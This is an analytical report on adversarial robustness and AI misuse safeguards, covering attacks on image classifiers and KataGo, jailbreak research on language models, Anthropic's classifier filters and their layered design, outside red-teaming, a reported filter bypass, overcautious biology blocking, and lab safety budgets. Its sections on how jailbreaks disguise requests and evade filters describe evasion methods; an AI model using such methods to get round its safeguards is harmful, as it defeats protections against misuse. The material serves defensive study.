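*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more computing power, which a rich company could supply, would close the remaining 26-point gap. The team, which built the 2024 record-holder, trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of artificial photographs, 233 combinations in all, and fitted curves to the results. On those curves, accuracy under attack rises slowly with computing power and levels off near 90%.

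To see why it stopped there, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network had got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. The team judged that 727 of the photographs no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some plainly showed a different one. If people could correctly label everything the network did, their average score on the whole attacked set would be about 90%. That would put the network about 17 points short of human performance, not 26. However, three researchers are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, not human eyesight.

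Closing even the smaller gap would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than a billion times what the record-holder needed. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the estimate. But in 2024 no company could have solved this small problem by spending more on the methods it had.

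### Why detection is not the easy part

Training a system to notice altered photographs and refuse to answer is nearly as hard as training it to classify them correctly, though many researchers assumed it would be easier. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a reliable classifier.

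Suppose a detector is reliable for alterations of up to 8 steps. It labels the original photograph correctly, and it either rejects every altered version or labels it correctly. Now take a photograph that someone has altered by up to 4 steps, and classify it as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the photograph, use its label.
2. If it rejects the photograph, search all the images within 4 steps of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

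The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Every image in the search is within 4 + 4 = 8 steps of the original, and any image the detector accepts within that distance gets the right label, so the answer is correct. A detector that works up to a distance ε can therefore be turned into a classifier that works up to ε/2, and Tramèr proved a similar result in the other direction. Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits but correct only one.

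The proof ignores computing time. Step 2 would take impossibly long with a real network, so nobody can use the resulting classifier. Tramèr argues that the result should still surprise us, because nobody knows how to build a more robust classifier even with unlimited time to search, and the evidence suggested that lack of data was a bigger obstacle than lack of computing. This part of the argument is a judgement about the state of the field, and it could be overturned if someone found a way to make classifiers more robust through slow computation.

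Tramèr then checked 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% implied a classifier that would also score 75%, but the best known classifier scored 30% at the corresponding distance. The most likely explanation is that most of the inventors had tested their detectors on attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

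So a company can't assume that flagging attacks is easy just because it doesn't require the right label. But the theorem counts every rejected honest input as an error, so it doesn't rule out a cautious detector that rejects a fifth of them, which may be good enough for a payment firm that can ask flagged customers a few questions. The theorem also covers only detectors that use the input itself, while a platform can look at the sender's bank account and history.

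### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak strategy

Go programs should be easier to defend than image classifiers. They play far better than any human, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and they learn by playing millions of games against an opponent that is also trained to win. But that opponent is a copy of the program, so weaknesses that the copy never exploits can survive.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not see the network's internal numbers. It first learned to make KataGo end games too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Adding a simple rule stopped this attack completely.

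The team then trained an attacker against the repaired version, and the attacker found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo misjudged as safe, and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat the best humans, the attacker won 97% of games against the original version and 96% against the repaired one. With 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

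The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. KataGo's losses to it are stronger evidence against the capability argument than any comparison between ad targeting and fraud detection, because KataGo failed at Go, the task at which it was superhuman.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, it won 47% of games.

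In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version.

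| Repair | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the attackers had different amounts of training. Every successful attack in the table used some variation of the ring. A human novice can learn to avoid the trick after seeing it once, but programs that had practised against many rings still misjudged slightly different ones.

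The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. This attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest defences that keep learning while someone attacks them, much as email providers retrain their spam filters.

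### Harder problems with language models

Image classification and Go have clear rules, which language models lack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models may waste another decade. Two of the four researchers are at the AI company Anthropic and two are at ETH Zurich. They first circulated the paper in 2025, before publishing it at the machine-learning conference ICML.

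They argue first that the problems are harder to define. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but people disagree about whether a model's reply is harmful. There is also no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because an attacker can write anything, hold a long conversation or, with some models, retrain the model.

The problems are also harder to solve for text. An attacker can improve an altered photograph in small steps by calculating which changes increase the model's loss. Text changes only in whole words or pieces of words, so automated searches work badly and skilled people still find the best attacks. Engineers therefore can't easily generate strong attacks to train against.

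Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another has produced something harmful, and the judging model makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice, so an attack that worked last month may fail today because the model has changed.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They are more hopeful that researchers can make progress by splitting the problem into measurable parts, such as one kind of harm at a time.

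Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, which is naturally harder. Another is that language models have a simpler job than image classifiers, because a model must never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, while a classifier must label some pictures "cat" and not others. They answer that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions.

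Other critics say developers can make failures rare by surrounding a model with several safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test defences that are complicated and secret. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as mostly progress in the average case, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack.

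Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks often fail even against models with no special defences, and that breaking a model can take considerable manual work. This may mean that the models are becoming more secure or that the automated attacks are weak. They lean towards the second explanation because other researchers succeeded nearly 100% of the time by combining human-written attacks with automated search.

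Image classifiers' accuracy under attack has risen from 60% to 74% since 2019, and beating KataGo takes more computing than it did. "No progress" is therefore too harsh a description if progress means making attacks harder, though it is fair if progress means stopping every attack.

### Attackers who have to pay

Attackers in laboratory tests have advantages that most real ones lack. They often know exactly how the defence works, can try as often as they like, and face a system that doesn't change while they study it. Researchers give them these advantages because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail once the secret gets out.

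A real attacker has to pay for failures. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. A researcher who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed and report that the system is broken. A fraudster who loses a $20 account with each failure will lose about $1,980 in accounts for each success. As with spam, this cost would stop only attackers who earn little from each victim.

Real attackers also aren't bound by the laboratory rules. A scammer can use a different photograph instead of keeping within 8/255 of an existing one. Attackers can also share what they learn. Training the attacker that found KataGo's weakness took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics chip, which would cost roughly $107,000 at $2 an hour. But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team then studied its games and learned to use the ring trick without a computer's help. Playing on a public server under normal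 conditions, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. Other players then used the trick against several other leading programs.

Go players had used KataGo for about three years before this, and apparently none had noticed the weakness. A flaw can stay hidden for a long time when few people have a reason to look for it. Fraudsters have a much better reason to look than Go players did, and the first to succeed can sell the method to the rest.

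## Misuse filters on frontier AI models

People also look for ways around the safeguards of AI models and share what they find. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to break its rules. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject, such as chemical weapons, so anyone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

The companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, seem well placed to prevent misuse. They employ many of the best machine-learning engineers, and they can check every request and answer as long as they run the model on their own computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of the capability argument. He argues that the risk of someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how they are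 tested. He thinks the right choices can make that risk very small, though never zero.

### The layers of defence

Developers begin by training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. But the model is also trained to be helpful, and many jailbreaks work by making a dangerous request look like one it should answer.

A company can back up this training with a misuse filter, usually a smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. When someone finds a new jailbreak, engineers can retrain the filter without changing the main model.

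Companies also watch accounts over time, because someone can split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless individually. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company can also reserve its strongest model, or a version with fewer filters, for people it has vetted.

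### Constitutional Classifiers

How much does a filter add to a model's own training? Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested this at Anthropic. They built their filters in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone to acquire restricted chemicals.
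2. A language model used the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful requests and answers.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples and disguised some of them with known jailbreaks.
4. The team trained one filter on the requests and another on the answers. The answer filter updates its estimate with each word or piece of a word that the main model writes, so it can stop an answer halfway.

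The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted part of the information. The team traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let a few more sentences through after the filter was triggered.

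This prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, did much better. In automated tests, the model with its filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not on the later version with the low refusal rate.

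A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described Anthropic's redesign of the filters. Attackers had got past the older ones by disguising a request and its answer so that neither looked dangerous alone. The new filters assess the two together. In the final design, a check that uses very little compute monitors the main model's internal activity while it writes, and sends the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a full filter. The check and the full filter make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

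The table shows how each design performed. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
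| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final design | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The filters clearly became much cheaper to run. If the older filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did, the final design adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older filters in their own table refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like fall is about a third.

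The gain in security is less certain. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak for the final design that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

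A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The model scored 74% normally, 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. The gap between the two disguises is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that lower the score less.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

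Companies have reasons to publish flattering tests of their own filters, so outside testing matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier models. Its staff pose as attackers with the companies' cooperation, and by December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

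Jailbreaking has become much harder for at least some systems. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one with a publicly known jailbreak, but more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to defeat the other. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". Two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, are limited evidence for that claim. Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. Testers got help with other kinds of misuse much more easily, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

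Seven hours of an expert's time costs only $1,400 at $200 an hour. But most people who might want to do harm are not experts at jailbreaking, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, though, a novice only has to copy it, so a developer also needs to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

The institute compared models' scores on a general test of ability with their resistance to attack, and found that ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort and money a company had put into them. A company's skill at building models is therefore poor evidence that its filters will be good. But if effort and money do produce stronger safeguards, a leading company with weak ones has probably chosen to put little into them.

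### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software because it thought its filters were not good enough for a wider release. Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards.

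On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another filter targeted attempts to train competing models on its answers. When a filter flags a request, Anthropic tells the user and has a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Honest users lose much less from a slightly worse answer than from no answer, so Anthropic could block requests on weaker suspicion. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

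Paid outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

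Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, it gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong incentive to say this, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99% of the time. As with spam filters retrained on padded messages, the fix had a drawback, since Fable 5 now refused more harmless requests for help with ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

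Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. In August it rewrote the filter's rules with help from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests redirected to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new filter still catches dangerous requests, so most of the biology requests blocked at launch must have been harmless by Anthropic's later standard.

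On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also delayed the training of the next model and asked for laws that would block companies from deploying models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

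### When filters limit sales

A company that sells access to models normally wants to release its best one, so if Anthropic could have cheaply built a good enough filter, it would have had every reason to do so and start selling. The pause is therefore decent evidence that the company could not do so in November. Like Meta's compliance in Taiwan, it is better evidence of how hard the problem is than anything the company says, because Anthropic stood to earn money from a better filter and still did not have one.

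The strength of this evidence depends on how much the pause costs Anthropic, which nobody outside the company knows. Anthropic can still sell the models it has already released. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 7% after Amodei's essay appeared. Investors evidently did not expect the measures in the essay to hurt the company much. A reputation for caution may also be valuable to a company that critics had just called unsafe.

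The pause also suggests that Anthropic lacked a filter that could stop the dangerous uses and leave enough of the valuable ones. It could still have stopped more misuse by blocking more requests, as any company can. For example, it could have released a new model that answered no questions about security or biology.

Some of that inability probably came from earlier choices. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. If it could double the team in a month, it could presumably have done so earlier. The biology filter improved greatly within two months of the launch, so extra work still helped. Anthropic might have had a better filter by November if it had put more people on the problem in 2025, though there is no way to tell whether it would have been good enough.

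### The same question from a defender and an attacker

Even the best possible filter would make some mistakes. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in a piece of software may intend to fix them or exploit them. The request and the right answer can be identical in both cases, and then the text does not show which one the programmer intends.

Biology has the same difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A well-trained person with bad intentions can describe a weapon project as this kind of research.

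The low base rate of misuse makes this worse. Suppose users send a model 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 of these is truly dangerous. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are hypothetical, though the last is close to what Cunningham and colleagues measured.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
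|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 50,000 | 99,949,000 | 99,999,000 |
| All requests | 50,950 | 99,949,050 | 100,000,000 |

The filter classifies more than 99.9% of all requests correctly, but its precision is under 2%, so it flags about 53 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Banning everyone it flags would be absurd. Sending their requests to a weaker model is worthwhile if a dangerous answer does more than 53 times as much harm as a needless downgrade, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. Meta's 95% threshold for banning scam advertisers makes the opposite trade-off, accepting more missed scams to avoid wrongful bans.

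The 50,000 false alarms will fall unevenly, because most users never mention a virus or a software flaw. If each user sends 20 requests a day, there are 5 million users. Suppose half of the false alarms fall on 5,000 biologists and security researchers. Each of them then has five requests flagged every day, a quarter of the total, while other users have one flagged about every 200 days. A product with an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can therefore be much less useful to the people who could do the most good with it.

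Account monitoring helps catch the senders of the 50 dangerous requests that the filter misses, because someone planning an attack will usually send many requests, and the filter will flag some of them. But a monitor that looks for accounts with repeated flags will also pick out the 5,000 researchers.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters protect a model only while its developer runs it. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which lets anyone run and adapt a copy without the developer's filters. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques also remove a model's trained refusals cheaply, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The institute calls the early evidence promising in places but says it is unclear how well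 this works in practice.

In late 2025 the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a perfect filter on a closed model delays a given kind of misuse by four to eight months, after which attackers move to a downloadable model without a filter. In six months, software companies can find and repair many flaws if they get a strong model first, as Anthropic's restricted release in April allowed. The same delay is much less useful against a new disease, because building up vaccines and hospitals takes longer.

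A company that publishes its model's weights can't solve this problem with better filtering. Publishing them may be a reasonable choice, since researchers and small firms gain a lot from models they can run themselves. But the company made that choice, so it can't fairly present its later lack of control as something imposed on it.

### Identity checks, delay and more refusals

A critic can reply that firms could reduce misuse without a better filter by checking who their users are, waiting longer to release models, or refusing more requests.

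Identity checks address the problem a filter can't solve from the text alone. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to show that their research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that without such access, its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. These checks would cost little. Even at $500 for each thorough check, vetting the 5,000 researchers in the example would cost $2.5 million.

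The greater burden falls on people without an institution behind them, such as students, independent security researchers and tiny companies. A real affiliation also doesn't prove good intentions. American intelligence agencies believe several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and such programmes can employ qualified scientists with genuine papers.

Checking every user's identity, as Google did with advertisers, would do less to reveal intentions but would make bans harder to escape. Testers in the final round of Cunningham and colleagues' experiment made about 114 attempts an hour, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, or roughly 3,400 attempts at that pace. If the filter flags half of these and the company closes any account with 20 flags, the attacker needs 85 accounts, which cost $17,000 if each usable identity costs $200. That cost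 would stop most hobbyists but no government. The same rule would close an honest biologist's account in four days, so a company could adopt it only after vetting the biologists. Checking all 5 million users would cost $100 million at the $20 per person that a vendor once quoted Meta, and some users would switch to a competitor that didn't check identities.

Delay costs the company sales and keeps a useful model from everyone, including the great majority who never ask about anything dangerous. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Waiting is more worthwhile if someone uses the time to improve the filters or repair the software that attackers would target. The benefit shrinks once downloadable models have caught up, so a year's delay would probably achieve little more than an eight-month one.

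Refusing more requests is the quickest of the three, and Anthropic did it in June. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that users had already complained about the company's filters blocking harmless requests. Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would bring more complaints, but it could accept them because more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. Biologists were affected most. Even after the August update, Fable 5 sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

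## Safety budgets at frontier AI companies

Anthropic doubled the staff on its cybersecurity safeguards in a month, and its biology filter improved greatly within two months of Fable 5's launch. Extra effort helped there, but this does not show that companies spending tens of billions of dollars on more capable AI could make it safe by spending more on safety. That version of the capability argument is based on a company's wealth instead of its skill. It is also about alignment, which a filter cannot provide. Alignment means making the model itself pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking.

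### 20% of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

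The same people told Fortune that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the July 2023 total every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Because the promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team's share could also shrink as the company added chips. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by that date and had a million a few years later, giving the team 20,000 would keep the promise but amount to only 2% of the company's computing power.

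Fortune's account is decent evidence of unwillingness, because a company can reassign chips whenever its leaders decide to, and these leaders had received specific requests. The evidence would be stronger if the sources were named. The account is not evidence that OpenAI could have solved the problem. The team existed for about ten months of its planned four years, and nobody can tell what it would have achieved with the full 20%.

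In the month the team broke up, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) in the journal Science. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This would cover a wide range of work, including tests for dangerous abilities and research on what happens inside a model. They based the one-third figure on a judgement about priorities, not on an estimate of what the work would cost.

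Anthropic stated its November 2026 promises in people and days, not as shares of its budget. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the second group includes several of the most senior people in capability research. These moves would be hard to fake because employees know which of their colleagues have changed jobs, but the staff numbers can't be converted into a share of the budget.

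### What counts as safety spending

A company can measure the computing power it uses for safety, but safety's share of its whole budget is harder to define, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Nolan defines alignment partly as how well a model follows its user's instructions, and any customer would pay for that. Businesses also want a model that refuses to insult their customers, and they want to know how it performs before they rely on it. Constantin reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes make it harder for a criminal or a foreign government to steal a dangerous model, but they also protect the company's most valuable property.

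The following figures are invented, for a company that spends $10 billion a year on research and development.

| Work | Spending | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Research on aligning future models | $0.2 billion | Few of today's customers |
| Training current models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | $0.8 billion | Customers |
| Misuse filters and account monitoring | $0.6 billion | The company, through fewer lawsuits |
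| Security | $0.9 billion | The company, through fewer thefts |
| Testing before release | $0.5 billion | Customers and product teams |
| Everything else | $7.0 billion | |

The company spends 2% of its budget on safety if it counts only the first row, and 30% if it counts the first five. To reach one-third on the broad definition, it needs to shift another $333 million, which it could spend on security it already planned to buy. To reach the same share on the narrow definition, it would have to spend about seventeen times as much on alignment research.

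Outsiders can't do this sum for a real company. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development costs, but not to separate safety from the rest. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to file a prospectus describing its finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the prospectus at length. Its ten main takeaways cover the company's cash, computing contracts and voting rights, but include no amount for safety.

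Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That would be natural in a document for investors, who may see such costs as lost profit. When speaking to the public, however, the company has a reason to make its safety spending look generous, so any figure it published would need the same definition for both audiences.

### Counting publications

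Finke (2026) had no budgets to compare, so *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications. Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a trend for each company.

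The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell over the years, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally. But the margins of error overlapped or nearly overlapped.

Commenters on a forum copy of Finke's study found a more serious problem. Finke had not searched the separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, so those missing posts may explain part of the fall. Another commenter pointed out that companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better frontier model, while DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with such models. Withholding research makes a company's safety share look larger, and DeepMind's other science makes its share look smaller, so these shares are a poor basis for comparing companies.

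Publications are an even worse guide to spending. Suppose a company publishes ten safety papers that cost $1 million each and ten capability papers that cost $20 million each, and spends another $1.79 billion on secret capability research. Safety would make up half of its publications but 0.5% of its research spending. Finke acknowledged that the study counts every publication equally and that its connection to what people really want to know is doubtful.

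### Cash and commitments

Anthropic could afford to raise the share it spends on safety, whatever the true figure is. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October. One per cent of the remaining cash would pay 1,000 researchers $1 million each for a year and leave $310 million for chips. The November share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, though some of this may have gone to existing shareholders selling their own shares.

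The company needs some of this cash for other spending. In an opinion piece, *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) points to nearly $900 billion of spending commitments, most of them stretching into the 2030s. The October cash would cover about 15% of them, and future sales have to cover most of the rest. A company in this position has a strong reason to put its best people on the next product, but it could still find $1.3 billion for safety.

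Anthropic would also find it hard to blame its investors for cuts to safety spending, because ordinary shareholders have little power to force them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake generally chooses most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

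Anthropic's reserves are good evidence that it can pay for much more safety work, but they are no evidence that the work would succeed. Similarly, Meta's revenue was no evidence that more enforcement would have stopped scams.

### Does competition hold spending down?

Critics who think AI companies underinvest in safety usually blame competition. Suppose $1 billion of extra safety work would reduce the expected harm from accidents by $5 billion, but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm. A company that counted only its own costs would not spend $1 billion to save itself $500 million, even though the public would gain. The same gap between private and public costs can make a platform's ban threshold too high. If the work also delayed a model and lost the company $2 billion of sales to a rival, the private cost would rise to $3 billion, six times the private benefit. A law that made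 every company do the same work would remove much of the cost of falling behind, because rivals would be delayed too.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. The statement concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. It accuses Anthropic of warning that AI built this way could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". A larger safety budget would not answer this complaint if Anthropic kept racing at the same speed.

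Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the signatories included Nobel and Turing Award winners, but also Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement for faster AI development. They probably disagree about how much AI companies should spend on safety, so the number of signatures doesn't settle whether the companies spend too little.

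Anthropic says that competition limits what it can do alone. It argued in its February 2026 policy, quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mowshowitz reads much the same argument in the prospectus, that AI-assisted development of AI is at the core of the business and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone but a much weaker one against spending more on safety, because a company with $131 billion can hire safety researchers without stopping anything else.

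Competition can also encourage responsible practices. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, since it justifies his company's strategy. But it is plausible, because skilled staff are hard to replace and can choose where they work.

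### Staff, time and ideas

If skilled staff are that hard to find, a lack of money may not be the main limit on safety research. Suppose an alignment project takes 12 months, of which researchers spend three waiting for chips and nine designing experiments and checking results. Unlimited chips would shorten the project to nine months. If the researchers instead spent nine months waiting for chips, unlimited chips would shorten it to three. Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI's team was short of chips in 2024, but other teams may have been short of something else.

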